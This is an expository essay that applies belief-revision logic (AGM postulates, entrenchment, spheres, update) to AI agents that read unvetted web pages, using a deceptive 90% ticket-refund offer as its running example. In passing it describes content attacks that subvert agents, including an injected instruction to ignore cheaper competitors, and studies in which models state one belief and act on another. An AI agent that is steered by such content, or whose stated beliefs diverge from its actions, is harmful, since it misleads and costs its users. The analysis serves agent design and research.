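# How tool-using AI agents should accept and revise beliefs from unreliable or adversarial sources

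## What it means for a tool-using agent to believe something

Belief revision is the branch of logic and philosophy that studies how a reasoner should change its beliefs when it learns something new. This old question now matters in practice because of AI agents, which are language models that search the web and act on what they read, for example by writing a report or buying a ticket. Nobody has vetted most of the pages they read. Some are out of date, some are slanted, and some are written to deceive. The agent has to decide which claims to believe, doubt or reject.

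Much of the formal theory of belief revision starts after an agent has decided to accept a claim. Its standard form is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out in 1985. The model describes how to adjust existing beliefs to fit a new claim, and assumes that the claim should be accepted.

### The agent loop and a generous refund

A language model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, such as a search engine, a page reader or a payment form. It writes a request to use one of them, called a tool call. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result, called an observation, to the model's input text. The model then reads the whole text again and writes its next step. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or runs out of steps. Later steps depend on earlier observations, so information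 the agent read at step four can affect a search at step five and a payment at step nine, long after the model last considered the source.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, describes a seller whose web page offers airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. Suppose an agent buying a flight opens that page. The agent already believes that this is an ordinary ticket seller and that ordinary ticket sellers give no such refund. Together these beliefs imply that the seller will not pay the refund, so the agent cannot consistently accept the claim that the seller will pay and keep both beliefs. It can reject the claim, decide that this seller is not ordinary, or decide that ordinary sellers do sometimes refund 90% of the fare. Logic rules out holding all three beliefs at once but does not determine which one to drop.

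The wrong choice can cost money. If a rival sells the same seat for £80, the £100 ticket is a bad buy unless p is true, in which case it costs £10.

### Where a claim can sit

A claim can sit in four places in such a system, and "the agent believes it" means something a little different in each.

The oldest layer is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. The belief that ordinary ticket sellers don't give 90% refunds is presumably stored there, since no page in this run supplied it. A belief in the weights is a standing disposition to answer and plan as if a claim were true. When the prompt contains nothing relevant, the model will mostly do this however a question about ticket sellers is worded.

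The context is the text in front of the model during one run: the task, the tool calls and the observations so far. Claim p enters here. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model can pick up new information from its context and adjust its outputs, but keeps none of this in its weights afterwards. A belief in the context therefore belongs to the run rather than the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which stretch of reasoning the model was continuing, even though the weights and the evidence were the same.

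Many agents also store memories in a file or database that they write to in one run and read in another. Suppose an agent records "this seller refunds 90%" and finds the note a month later. The agent believes the note if it retrieves it and relies on it, but it can't tell from retrieval alone whether the note is still true. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) makes this point about assistants that remember their users, since a user may have taken back a stored remark. The tests covered users' opinions, on models of the GPT-4o generation, but the same problem applies to any note without a date and a source.

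Finally, an agent can act on a claim without ever writing it down. An agent that pays £100 when the same seat costs £80 elsewhere is in effect relying on the refund, even if its reasoning never mentions one. Schlichtkrull likewise says that an agent can believe a document explicitly, by passing it on for further processing, or implicitly, by reasoning from it and acting on it.

An agent's weights, context, memory and actions can conflict. The weights may incline the model to ¬p while a page in its context contains p, its memory holds a stale note, and the agent makes a purchase anyway. A working definition that covers all four is that an agent believes a claim if it relies on the claim in its answers and actions. A rough test of reliance is to delete the claim, or replace it with its opposite, and see whether the agent answers or acts differently. A sentence in the context that doesn't affect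 the agent's answers or actions is not a belief by this standard.

### Whether language models believe anything

Calling any of this belief is contentious. Philosophers have no universally accepted theory of belief, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes, and ascribing beliefs to AI systems risks treating them as human. Whether an agent has beliefs depends largely on the theory one adopts. Dispositionalists hold that an agent believes something if it is disposed to behave in fitting ways, while interpretationists hold that it does if the belief makes best sense of its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs under all viable theories of these kinds, leaving aside those that define belief partly by conscious experience.

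Representationalists also require an internal state that stands for the claim and plays the right role in guiding behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the worry that such states may be unstable in language models. If a model's internal representation of a claim guides its behaviour under one prompt but not another, it is doubtful that the representation counts as a belief.

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ask what rational belief revision would amount to in a language model. Model editing means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to some question. A model trained on text by many authors may simulate whichever author the prompt calls up rather than hold beliefs of its own, in which case an editor cannot say whose belief has changed. Or it may be more like a database, which has no aim of its own to be consistent,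 so that the people who built it are responsible for any contradictions. Hase and colleagues also see little reason why learning to predict the next word of a fixed body of text should teach a model to revise beliefs when it receives new information. Finally, a model can put 80% probability on a plain answer, or it can be nearly certain to write "I am 80% sure", and it is unclear which of these reflects its actual confidence.

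Hase and colleagues do not conclude from this that models lack beliefs. Later training rewards truthful and consistent answers, which may push a model towards a view of its own, though nobody knows how far. They also cite evidence that models in training sometimes learn more from more informative sources, which looks like a basic form of rational updating.

The working definition follows the behavioural theories, mostly because the agent's behaviour is what affects its user. Herrmann and Levinstein set a stricter standard, with four tests for a belief-like state inside a model. The state should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in working out what to write. The working definition includes only the last of these. Herrmann and Levinstein were sceptical of inferring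 stable beliefs from behaviour alone, partly because a language model makes no long-term plans and only outputs text. That reason applies less to an agent that compares fares, buys a ticket and leaves a record of what it did.

Later measurements give the behavioural view a fair amount of support. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its responses to some questions and used it to predict its responses to others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared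 with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. All of these were one-off decisions, though, so the study did not test models that act in a loop and accumulate observations.

A model's stated beliefs can differ from those it acts on. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured all the relevant information the model had, knowing the decision as well would not help predict the true diagnosis. By their main statistical test, it did help in every pairing of model and task. The improvement was modest for the stronger models. Knowing the decision cut the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, compared with about 15%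 for Llama 4 Scout.

A model can also fail to act on information that it has. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, watched gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, find its way through a text maze with a key and a locked door. They defined the belief-action gap as

R = max over a′ of E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

where a is the move the model made, a′ ranges over the moves it could have made, g is the value it appears to put on where a move leads, and E averages over its estimated beliefs about its situation. R is zero when the model makes the move that its own beliefs and values recommend. Over 3,194 decisions R averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced a move at once and 0.268 after the model had reasoned, so reasoning narrowed the gap without closing it. The value estimates are shaky, since even after reasoning they predicted only 45% of held-out moves,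 with four moves to choose from. Three individual cases are easier to interpret: the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction, and chose that direction anyway.

What an agent says is not enough to establish what it believes. An agent that tells its user "I doubt this refund" and then pays the £100 is acting as if the refund is legitimate, so it half believes that it is. Long runs make an agent's beliefs harder to establish. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' changes of belief during repeated games with those prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for adjusting probabilities to evidence. Early on, the changes in the models' internal states followed the rule much better than the changes they put into words. Both got worse as play went on.

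### Receiving, accepting and revising

An agent receives a claim when the claim appears in its input, but it need not believe the claim. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that not every state that represents the world is a belief, because truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, and a false belief is defective for that reason alone. The agent can quote the refund offer and compare it with other offers without believing it. The agent has still observed that the page promises 90% back, which is a decent reason to doubt that this is an ordinary ticket seller.

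Acceptance is the decision to treat the input as true in further reasoning or action. A plain agent loop has no separate step for it. The decision happens, if at all, while the model writes its next step, and possibly not where the text shows it. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. In 753 decisions, the written reasoning contained an explicit commitment. In all but a handful of these, the model's preferred move had settled before that point, typically about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier. The model was choosing directions in a maze, not judging a web page, but the result suggests that an agent may accept a claim well before it writes a sentence such as "I will go with this seller".

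Revision means adding the accepted claim while removing enough old beliefs to stay consistent. If an agent believes s and s → ¬p, it must give up at least one of them when it accepts p. An agent can accept a claim without revising its other beliefs, as Hase and colleagues showed. They trained a model of 83 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on sentences about a semi-fictional world built from Wikidata. In this world some facts made others more likely, so that where a person studied affected the person's probable occupation. The researchers then edited single facts in the weights and compared the model's new probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. One edit changed where a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied. The model assigned high probability to the new university. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician,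 but in the model it did not. Across all the edits that should have changed a dependent fact, the model got the edited fact right every time and the dependent fact right 1% of the time.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a model this small proves little about large ones. Editing weights is also different from reading a page. But the experiment does separate taking in a fact from working out what else it changes, which are easy to confuse. An agent shouldn't try to work out every consequence, because, as Hase and colleagues point out, an agent that spent all its effort on keeping its beliefs coherent would neglect its other goals, which in this case include booking a flight.

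### Mistaken, biased and deceptive sources

Whether an agent should accept p depends a good deal on where p came from. Hase and colleagues criticize the usual model edit for consisting only of a prompt and an answer, with no source attached. People want a model to accept corrections from those they trust and resist falsehoods from those they don't. These aims call for opposite behaviour, so the claim alone is not enough to determine what a rational model should do with it.

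Suppose the agent buys the ticket and the £90 refund never comes. The seller may have made an honest mistake, such as forgetting to take down last year's offer. A second page by someone with independent knowledge has a good chance of exposing that error. A biased seller is harder to catch. It may give the refund only on fares that hardly anyone buys, and leave that condition off the page. Every sentence on the page can still be true, so checking them one by one finds nothing wrong. The agent has to look for what a source with less stake in the sale would have added.

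A seller may also have never meant to pay, and have written the promise only because it makes readers buy. A deceiver chooses claims for their effect and can plan for the agent's checks, so the deceiver may have produced the second page too.

Schlichtkrull counts slanted information, omission and lying as attacks by content when someone uses them to subvert an agent. Schlichtkrull contrasts the refund promise with a cruder message in which the seller tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. A filter can look for instructions like that one, but the refund promise is only a statement about the world, and its wording is the same whether the seller is honest, confused or dishonest.

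## How beliefs change once new information is accepted

Suppose the agent decides to believe the seller's promise and must now give up at least one of its old beliefs. The AGM model is a theory of how to make that change. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) still calls it the gold standard in the area.

### Beliefs as sentences

The model treats beliefs as sentences and represents them with letters. Here p stands for "this seller will refund 90% of the fare" and s for "this is an ordinary ticket seller". The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" (both may be true), and → means "if ... then". The agent's belief about ordinary sellers, applied to this one, becomes s → ¬p, which means that if the seller is ordinary, it will not pay the refund. The arrow means less than the English "if". The sentence s → ¬p is true in every case except when the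 seller is ordinary and pays the refund.

A sentence follows from others if it is true in every case where they are all true. For example, ¬p follows from s and s → ¬p. Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows from the sentences in A. A belief set K contains everything that follows from it, so K = Cn(K). No real agent has beliefs like this, because anyone who believes s would also have to believe "s, or the moon is made of cheese" and infinitely many other such sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi's answer is that K contains what an agent is committed to believing, which is usually more than it has worked out.

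### Expansion, contraction and revision

Expansion adds a sentence to K without removing any. The result, K+p, is everything that follows from K together with p, written Cn(K ∪ {p}), where ∪ combines the two sets. Expansion is enough when an agent learns something its beliefs don't rule out, such as that the seller takes credit cards. It fails for the refund promise because K already contains ¬p. No case makes both p and ¬p true, so by the definition above the expanded set would contain every sentence in the language, including that the ticket is free and that it costs a million pounds.

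Contraction removes a sentence and adds nothing. To contract by ¬p, the agent must delete more than ¬p itself, because s and s → ¬p together imply it. The resulting belief set, K÷¬p, must also exclude at least one of those two sentences.

Revision combines the two. The Levi identity, named after the same Isaac Levi, shows how:

K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p

To revise by p, the agent first contracts by the denial of p and then expands by p. After the contraction it has no opinion about the refund, so it can add p without contradicting itself. The expansion involves no choices, so the agent's final beliefs depend on how it carries out the contraction.

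### The six basic postulates

In this literature, a postulate is a condition that any rational operation should meet. In the table below, ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", ⊆ means "is contained in", and ↔ means "is true in exactly the same cases as".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The new belief set contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The agent believes the new claim. |
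| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | The agent gains no belief beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new claim together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If the old beliefs don't rule out the new claim, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | K∗p is consistent if p is consistent | The result contains no contradiction unless the new claim contradicts itself. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q is a logical truth, then K∗p = K∗q | Logically equivalent claims have the same effect. |

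The next section covers success, the most disputed of the six. Most of the others are weak requirements. Inclusion rules nothing out in the refund case, since K+p contains every sentence. Extensionality means, for example, that an agent should end up with the same beliefs whether the page says "the refund is 90% and it arrives in three days" or gives the two facts in the opposite order.

An agent can satisfy all six postulates and still behave absurdly. Suppose it handles a conflict by forgetting everything except the new claim and its consequences, so that when K contains ¬p, K∗p is Cn({p}). After reading the refund promise, it no longer believes that a rival sells the seat for £80 or that its user wants to fly anywhere. Its new belief set is still closed and consistent, contains p, and obeys the other three postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this operation to show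 that the postulates don't protect beliefs unconnected with the input.

The postulates are minimum requirements. According to *Belief Revision and Rational Inference*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed them as conditions that every reasonable way to revise beliefs should satisfy, without describing any one right way.

### Remainders and partial meet contraction

How should the agent choose what to drop? Take only the two beliefs that cause the trouble, the set B = {s, s → ¬p}. The agent has to contract this set by ¬p while losing as little as possible. A remainder is a subset that does not imply ¬p and that is as large as it can be, so that putting back any missing sentence would bring ¬p back with it. B has two remainders:

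{s} and {s → ¬p}

A selection function, γ, picks the best remainder, or several if they tie. The contracted set consists of the sentences that all the chosen remainders share. This is called partial meet contraction because it takes the intersection, or "meet", of the chosen remainders, which may be only some of them.

If γ picks {s → ¬p}, the agent keeps the rule and adds p, giving {s → ¬p, p}, which implies ¬s. An ordinary seller would not pay such a refund and this one will, so this seller is not ordinary. If γ picks {s}, the agent holds {s, p} and concludes that an ordinary seller can pay such a refund. If γ treats the two sets as equally good, the agent keeps only the sentences they share. They share none, so the agent is left with {p} and no view on whether the seller is ordinary.

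An agent that chooses more than one remainder gives up sentences that it could have kept by choosing only one. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the properties of the single-remainder method highly unrealistic. Alchourrón and Makinson had studied that method earlier, and *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) widened the study to contractions that keep the common part of several remainders.

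Let r be "it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow", about which the agent has no opinion. A belief set that contains ¬p also contains p → r and p → ¬r, because with the thin arrow a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. These two sentences together imply ¬p, so no remainder can contain both. But a remainder is as large as possible, so it always contains one of them. When the agent then adds p, it comes to believe either r or ¬r. The same argument works for any r, so an agent that always keeps a single remainder would have an opinion on every question it can express after accepting one surprising claim about a refund.

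Full meet contraction, which chooses all the remainders every time, errs the other way. Applied to a belief set, it produces the agent that forgets everything but the new claim. A sensible selection function lies between these extremes, and logic alone doesn't determine where. The paper *Belief Revision* describes this as a common conviction among people who work on the theory.

### Ranking beliefs by entrenchment

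A selection function may follow no pattern, keeping general rules on one occasion and dropping them on the next. Gärdenfors proposed that the agent instead rank its beliefs by how unwilling it should be to give them up, a ranking he called epistemic entrenchment. More entrenched beliefs are more useful in inquiry or deliberation. Laws of nature, for instance, explain a great deal, so the agent should generally give up a belief about a single fact before it gives up a law.

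Entrenchment has five postulates of its own. Write p ≤ q for "p is at most as entrenched as q".

- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- Dominance: if q follows from p, then p ≤ q. An agent can't give up q while keeping p, so p should be the easier one to lose.
- Conjunctiveness: either p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q). To give up "p and q", the agent has to give up at least one of them. Together with Dominance, this makes a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its weaker part.
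- Minimality: if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are the ones at the very bottom of the ranking.
- Maximality: only logical truths are at the very top.

The general rule that ordinary sellers don't give 90% refunds applies to every ticket site the agent will visit, while s concerns one web page. On Gärdenfors's advice, the rule should therefore be more entrenched than s. Suppose also that the agent's only reasons to believe ¬p are s and the rule. Then ¬p is only as entrenched as s, the weaker of the two.

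The agent can now work out which beliefs to keep. When it contracts by a sentence a that isn't a logical truth, it keeps a belief q if a is less entrenched than a ∨ q. Here a is ¬p. To decide whether to keep the rule s → ¬p, the agent compares ¬p with ¬p ∨ (s → ¬p). This disjunction is equivalent to s → ¬p, which is more entrenched than ¬p, so the agent keeps the rule.

To decide whether to keep s, the agent compares the entrenchment of ¬p with that of ¬p ∨ s. The second formula is equivalent to p → s, which means that if this seller pays refunds, it is still an ordinary seller. ¬p is equivalent to the conjunction of s → ¬p and p → s, and a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. The rule s → ¬p is more entrenched than ¬p, so p → s must be the less entrenched part, tied with ¬p. The agent therefore gives up s. After adding p, it believes that this seller pays refunds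 and is not an ordinary seller.

The outcome depends on the assumption about ¬p. Suppose the agent had separate and stronger grounds for expecting no refund, such as news that the seller is nearly bankrupt. Knowing that the rule outranks s would then no longer be enough. The agent would have to compare the rule with p → s, and it could keep s and drop the rule.

### Grove's spheres

Adam Grove's 1988 version of the theory ranks possible worlds instead of sentences. A possible world is a complete description of how things might be. If s and p are the only sentences in question, there are four possible worlds. An agent's beliefs rule out some worlds, so the more it believes, the fewer remain. The agent in the example believes s and ¬p, which leaves one world.

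Grove arranged the worlds in nested spheres around the ones compatible with K, using a picture that the philosopher David Lewis had drawn for statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Worlds nearer the centre are more plausible to the agent. The numbers below give the smallest sphere that contains each world, for an agent that trusts the rule more than it trusts s:

| | The seller will not pay (¬p) | The seller will pay (p) |
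|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seller (s) | 1 | 3 |
| Not an ordinary seller (¬s) | 2 | 2 |

To revise by p, the agent looks only at worlds where p is true and keeps the nearest ones. In the table, the nearest is the world in sphere 2 where an unusual seller pays. If the agent had put the ordinary seller who pays in sphere 2 and the unusual one in sphere 3, it would have kept s and dropped the rule. If it had put both in the same sphere, it would have kept both worlds and had no opinion about s.

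Contraction can be modeled the same way. To stop believing ¬p without yet believing p, the agent adds the nearest p-worlds to those it already allows. It then rules out fewer worlds, so it has fewer beliefs. The single-remainder method is odd because it adds exactly one world, and that world includes an answer to every question about the weather.

### What the representation theorems show

Remainders, entrenchment and spheres are closely related mathematically, although they look like rival methods. The results that establish this are called representation theorems. Each is a proof that an operation satisfies a particular list of postulates exactly when it can be constructed in a particular way.

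An operation on a belief set satisfies the six basic revision postulates exactly when it is a partial meet revision, which means partial meet contraction by ¬p followed by expansion by p. A similar theorem links six contraction postulates to partial meet contraction. Recovery, one of the contraction postulates, is controversial, and a later section discusses it.

The rankings correspond to a stronger set of postulates. Nothing in the basic six links what an agent gives up for one claim with what it gives up for a more detailed version of it. Two supplementary postulates, Superexpansion and Subexpansion, supply the link:

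K∗(p ∧ q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q

and, if ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p ∧ q).

Delgrande explains in *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence* that, taken together, the pair means revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then just adding q, as long as q doesn't conflict with the result of revising by p. Let q be "the refund comes in cash". Suppose an agent reads p, decides the seller isn't ordinary, and has no reason to rule out cash. It must also decide that the seller isn't ordinary if the page mentions cash from the start.

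Revision satisfies all eight postulates exactly when the selection function follows a transitive preference among remainders, or equivalently, when the agent revises by an entrenchment ranking or by a system of spheres. Grove's proof for spheres had a mistake in one direction, but the result stands because *On An Error In Grove's Proof* repairs the proof in two ways. Delgrande gives a common modern version, due to Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, that replaces the spheres with a single ranking of worlds. The worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs tie for most plausible, all others rank below them, and revision keeps the most plausible worlds where the input is true.

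An agent whose revisions obey all eight postulates therefore behaves as if it had a ranking, whether or not one exists anywhere in its weights or notes. Conversely, any ranking of this form, however foolish, produces revisions that obey the postulates. By this test, an agent that would give up "ordinary sellers never pay 90% refunds" before the name of a shop it saw once is just as rational as one with better judgment. Delgrande notes the general agreement that there is no single best revision operator, and *Belief Revision* allows that such rankings may reflect only personal preference.

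This is a serious gap for anyone building an agent. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, complain that the theory requires a ranking but offers limited guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts. They also point to how much computation a revision can take. In general the problem is co-NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to stay fast as the number of beliefs grows. Revising two sentences about a ticket seller is easy, but a long research task can leave an agent with thousands of beliefs. The agent would then probably have to approximate, with no assurance that the approximation still satisfies the postulates.

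### Belief sets and belief bases

The running example began with a belief base, the two sentences s and s → ¬p, rather than the infinite set of their consequences. An agent holds the beliefs in its belief base in their own right and derives all its other beliefs from them. An agent's notes are a belief base, since they are finite and don't include every consequence.

Two agents can believe exactly the same things and still have different bases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal to subsidize the steel industry and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the proposal and that Ms. Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. He infers from these that she will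 vote for it.

Then both learn that the party will not support the proposal. Abe drops his belief about the party but still thinks that Ms. Smith will vote in favour, because he never based that belief on the party's position. Bob still believes that her vote follows the party's position, so he concludes that she will not vote in favour. They now have opposite beliefs about her vote, although their belief sets were identical before the news. A theory that uses only belief sets can reproduce this by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions, while a belief base records the difference in the beliefs themselves.

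An agent that takes notes faces the same issue. Suppose it accepts the refund promise and writes down "this ticket costs £10 after the refund" as a separate fact. If it later learns that the seller won't pay the refund, it can delete the promise and still believe the ticket costs £10, much as Abe still believes in Ms. Smith's vote. If it had recorded only the £100 fare and the promise, and worked out the net price when needed, deleting the promise would also have removed the £10 price.

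Which beliefs an agent keeps also depends on how it splits its notes into sentences. If it stores s and s → ¬p separately, it can lose one and keep the other. If it stores them as a single sentence, "this is an ordinary seller, so there will be no refund", the only subset of that base that doesn't imply ¬p is the empty one, so the agent loses the general rule along with s. This happens even though both bases give the same belief set before the revision. If an agent keeps its notes in ordinary prose, which beliefs survive may well depend on incidental choices of style.

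Belief bases also handle contradiction better than belief sets. The only inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, so an agent that reaches it can't tell which sentences it believed before. An inconsistent base such as {s, s → ¬p, p} still has only three sentences, which the agent can inspect and repair. An agent can therefore revise a base in either of two orders. Internal revision contracts by ¬p and then adds p, as in the Levi identity. External revision adds p and then contracts by ¬p. External revision is closer to what happens in an agent loop after the agent accepts a page, because the new claim is already in the context with the beliefs it contradicts before any repair begins. The two orders have different logical properties, and neither is a special case of the other.

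### When the world has changed

So far the old beliefs and the new claim have concerned the same state of affairs, so if they conflict, at least one of them must be wrong. Often, though, they conflict because the world has changed. When a company raises Joe's salary by 5%, the figure in its database becomes out of date, even though it was correct before the raise. Katsuno and Mendelzon used this example in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) to distinguish revision, which takes in new information about an unchanged world, from update, which brings beliefs into line with a changed world. They argued that the AGM postulates need drastic modification before they fit update.

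Revision discards the possible worlds that don't fit the new information, while update works out how a reported change would alter each world the agent had considered possible. Suppose an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If it is told that the object is a book, it revises its beliefs and concludes that there is no magazine. If it is instead told that someone has just put a book on the table, it should update its beliefs and draw no conclusion about whether there is a magazine. The table now has only books on it if it held a book before, and both a book and a magazine if it held a magazine.

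When a page is out of date, the agent should update its belief rather than revise it. Suppose it reads on Monday that a rival sells the seat for £80, and on Thursday the payment form asks for £95. If the agent revises, it concludes that the £80 was false when it read it, and it has to explain the error, perhaps by giving up its belief that the rival's pages show correct fares. If it updates, it concludes that the fare was £80 and has gone up. It then has no reason to trust the rival's pages less, but it has some reason to check the other fares it noted on Monday. Theories of update usually assume inertia, which *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes as the default that things stay as they are unless something changes them. That default is reasonable for a seller's address but poor for air fares, which change often.

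Choosing between revision and update is easier if the agent dates its beliefs. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern argue that revision requires the truth of sentences to stay fixed, but the world itself can change. "The fare is £80" can be true on Monday and false on Thursday, but "the fare on Monday was £80" stays true. They show that if every sentence includes its time, update comes very close to meeting the requirements of AGM revision. It falls short only because the agent may be unable to compare some possibilities, and so may lack a complete ranking. Several variants of revision don't require one either. An agent that keeps notes should therefore write the date next to each fare. It can then hold both the old and new fares without contradiction, and has to give up only the belief that the fare stayed the same.

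Dates also guard against a problem that Friedman and Halpern identify in Katsuno and Mendelzon's kind of update, which always explains a surprise by a recent change. If a page from March promises the refund and a page from October says there is none, the agent will assume that the offer ended shortly before October, though it could just as well have ended in April. The timing doesn't matter to someone buying a ticket in October, but it does to a customer who bought one in June and wants to know whether to claim.

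### What the agent never has to decide

Every choice described so far concerns the agent's old beliefs, not whether to believe p. The agent decides which remainders to keep, how entrenched the rule about ordinary sellers is, how to split its notes, and whether an old fare was wrong or has since gone out of date. In Delgrande's account, revision assumes that the agent has "in some fashion or other" already decided to accept the new claim. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* likewise notes that the agent must have some good reason to prefer the input to what it believed before, but the theory doesn't define what counts as a good reason.

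The ranking already provides a fair measure of how hard a claim is to believe, which is the distance to the nearest world where the claim is true. In the table of spheres, the nearest world where the seller pays is in sphere 2. If the page had promised to refund the fare a thousand times over, the nearest world where that came true would be much further out. AGM revision uses the ranking only to find the nearest world where the claim is true, so the agent ends up believing the claim however far out that world is.

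## Why the standard theory accepts every input

The standard theory accepts every input because of its Success postulate, p ∈ K∗p, under which an agent believes any claim it revises by. In 1989 the philosopher Hans Rott described this postulate as "beyond controversy", according to *Belief Revision*, a critique of the field by Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls it the most controversial of the six basic postulates. Success causes trouble when an input contradicts itself, as web pages sometimes do. If a seller promises a refund at the top of a page and rules it out in the small print, an agent that revises by the whole page must believe the contradiction, and therefore every sentence in the language. Consistent claims can cause trouble too, because an agent may reasonably find some of them so implausible that nothing would make it believe them.

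### The argument for Success

Whether Success is reasonable depends on what counts as an input. The argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every input is either something the agent has observed or a claim it has already vetted.
2. Vetting is a separate task, which the agent finishes before revision begins.
3. Revision can therefore take the input as given and work out only what else has to change.

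Gärdenfors understood the theory in much this way. For him, K contains the sentences an agent accepts, and the agent revises by p only if it has come to accept p. *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* (Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern) grants that, on this reading, Success holds almost by definition.

The first premise doesn't fit the refund page. The agent has observed only text promising a refund, and nobody has vetted the promise. Gärdenfors himself described inputs more broadly. Pollock and Gillies quote him in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* as including both experience and information from other people or machines. A seller's web page fits that description, whether or not anyone has checked it.

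Even a first-hand observation may not be enough to change a belief. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land at the same time. She probably won't abandon her theory after one trial, though she may after several. The refund page is weaker evidence than her experiment because the seller gains from being believed.

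As for the second premise, a plain agent loop has no separate vetting step. A developer could add one, but the agent might not be able to finish vetting before it starts revising. To vet the promise, it would ask whether ordinary sellers pay such refunds and whether this seller is ordinary. Its current answers are s → ¬p and s, the same two beliefs that revision is supposed to reconsider.

The conclusion is also broader than the premises support. If only vetted claims can be inputs, K∗p should be undefined when p is a claim the agent would refuse, but the AGM postulates apply to every sentence in the language. *Belief Revision* raises the extreme case of a contradiction, which is hard to imagine anyone accepting, and also questions whether an agent should be open to every consistent sentence. Some beliefs may be so firm that the agent could never accept their denials.

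### Leaving the vetting to something else

Defenders of Success can reply that a theory of belief revision doesn't also have to judge which inputs are reliable. An accountant's rules for balancing the books are useful even though they don't detect forged receipts. Perhaps logic should be used to keep beliefs consistent, and inputs should be vetted with statistics or by people who know the subject.

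This division of labour can fail because vetting and revision draw on the same beliefs. Suppose the agent accepts p at the vetting step because it concludes that this seller is not ordinary, perhaps a start-up spending its investors' money to attract customers. The revision step receives only p, not the reason for accepting it. If the agent ranks s above the general rule, it keeps s and drops the rule. It now believes that an ordinary seller pays 90% refunds, although it accepted the refund only because it took this seller to be unusual.

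Pollock and Gillies object more generally that an agent always adds a claim on some basis, and that different bases lead to different beliefs. If the agent accepts p because a new law obliges every ticket seller to pay such refunds, it should give up the rule about ordinary sellers. If it accepts p because this seller is running a publicity stunt, it should give up s. The expression K∗p is the same in both cases. They propose that the agent revise by the whole argument from what it perceived to the claim, instead of by the claim alone.

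AGM permits the agent to revise by "p, and there is a new law", which gives the right result here. But when vetting the input, the agent then has to decide which reasons to pass on as well as which claims to accept, and the theory has no rule for either.

Boutilier and colleagues note that an observation the agent doesn't believe can still make it more willing to accept the same claim later. If the agent doubts the seller's promise and then finds a newspaper report of customers receiving their money, the promise and the report together should count for more than the report alone. A vetting step that discards the seller's page loses this effect, because the agent never revises its beliefs and the ranking stays the same.

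Even if the agent accepts the claim in a page's offer, it can learn less from the claim than from the fact that the page made it, because making such an offer is suspicious in itself. To derive AGM revision from their more general model, Friedman and Halpern had to assume that an observation gives the agent no information beyond the fact that it is true. That is a poor assumption for a page written to sell something.

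### Treating the page as a report

The other good defence keeps Success and changes the input. Let r be "this page says that the seller will refund 90%". Unless its page reader is faulty, the agent can accept r without risk, because the text is in its context. Boutilier and colleagues allow that Success may be acceptable for a robot whose inputs describe the readings of its sensors. *Belief Revision* likewise treats the reading as a reliable observation of an unreliable instrument.

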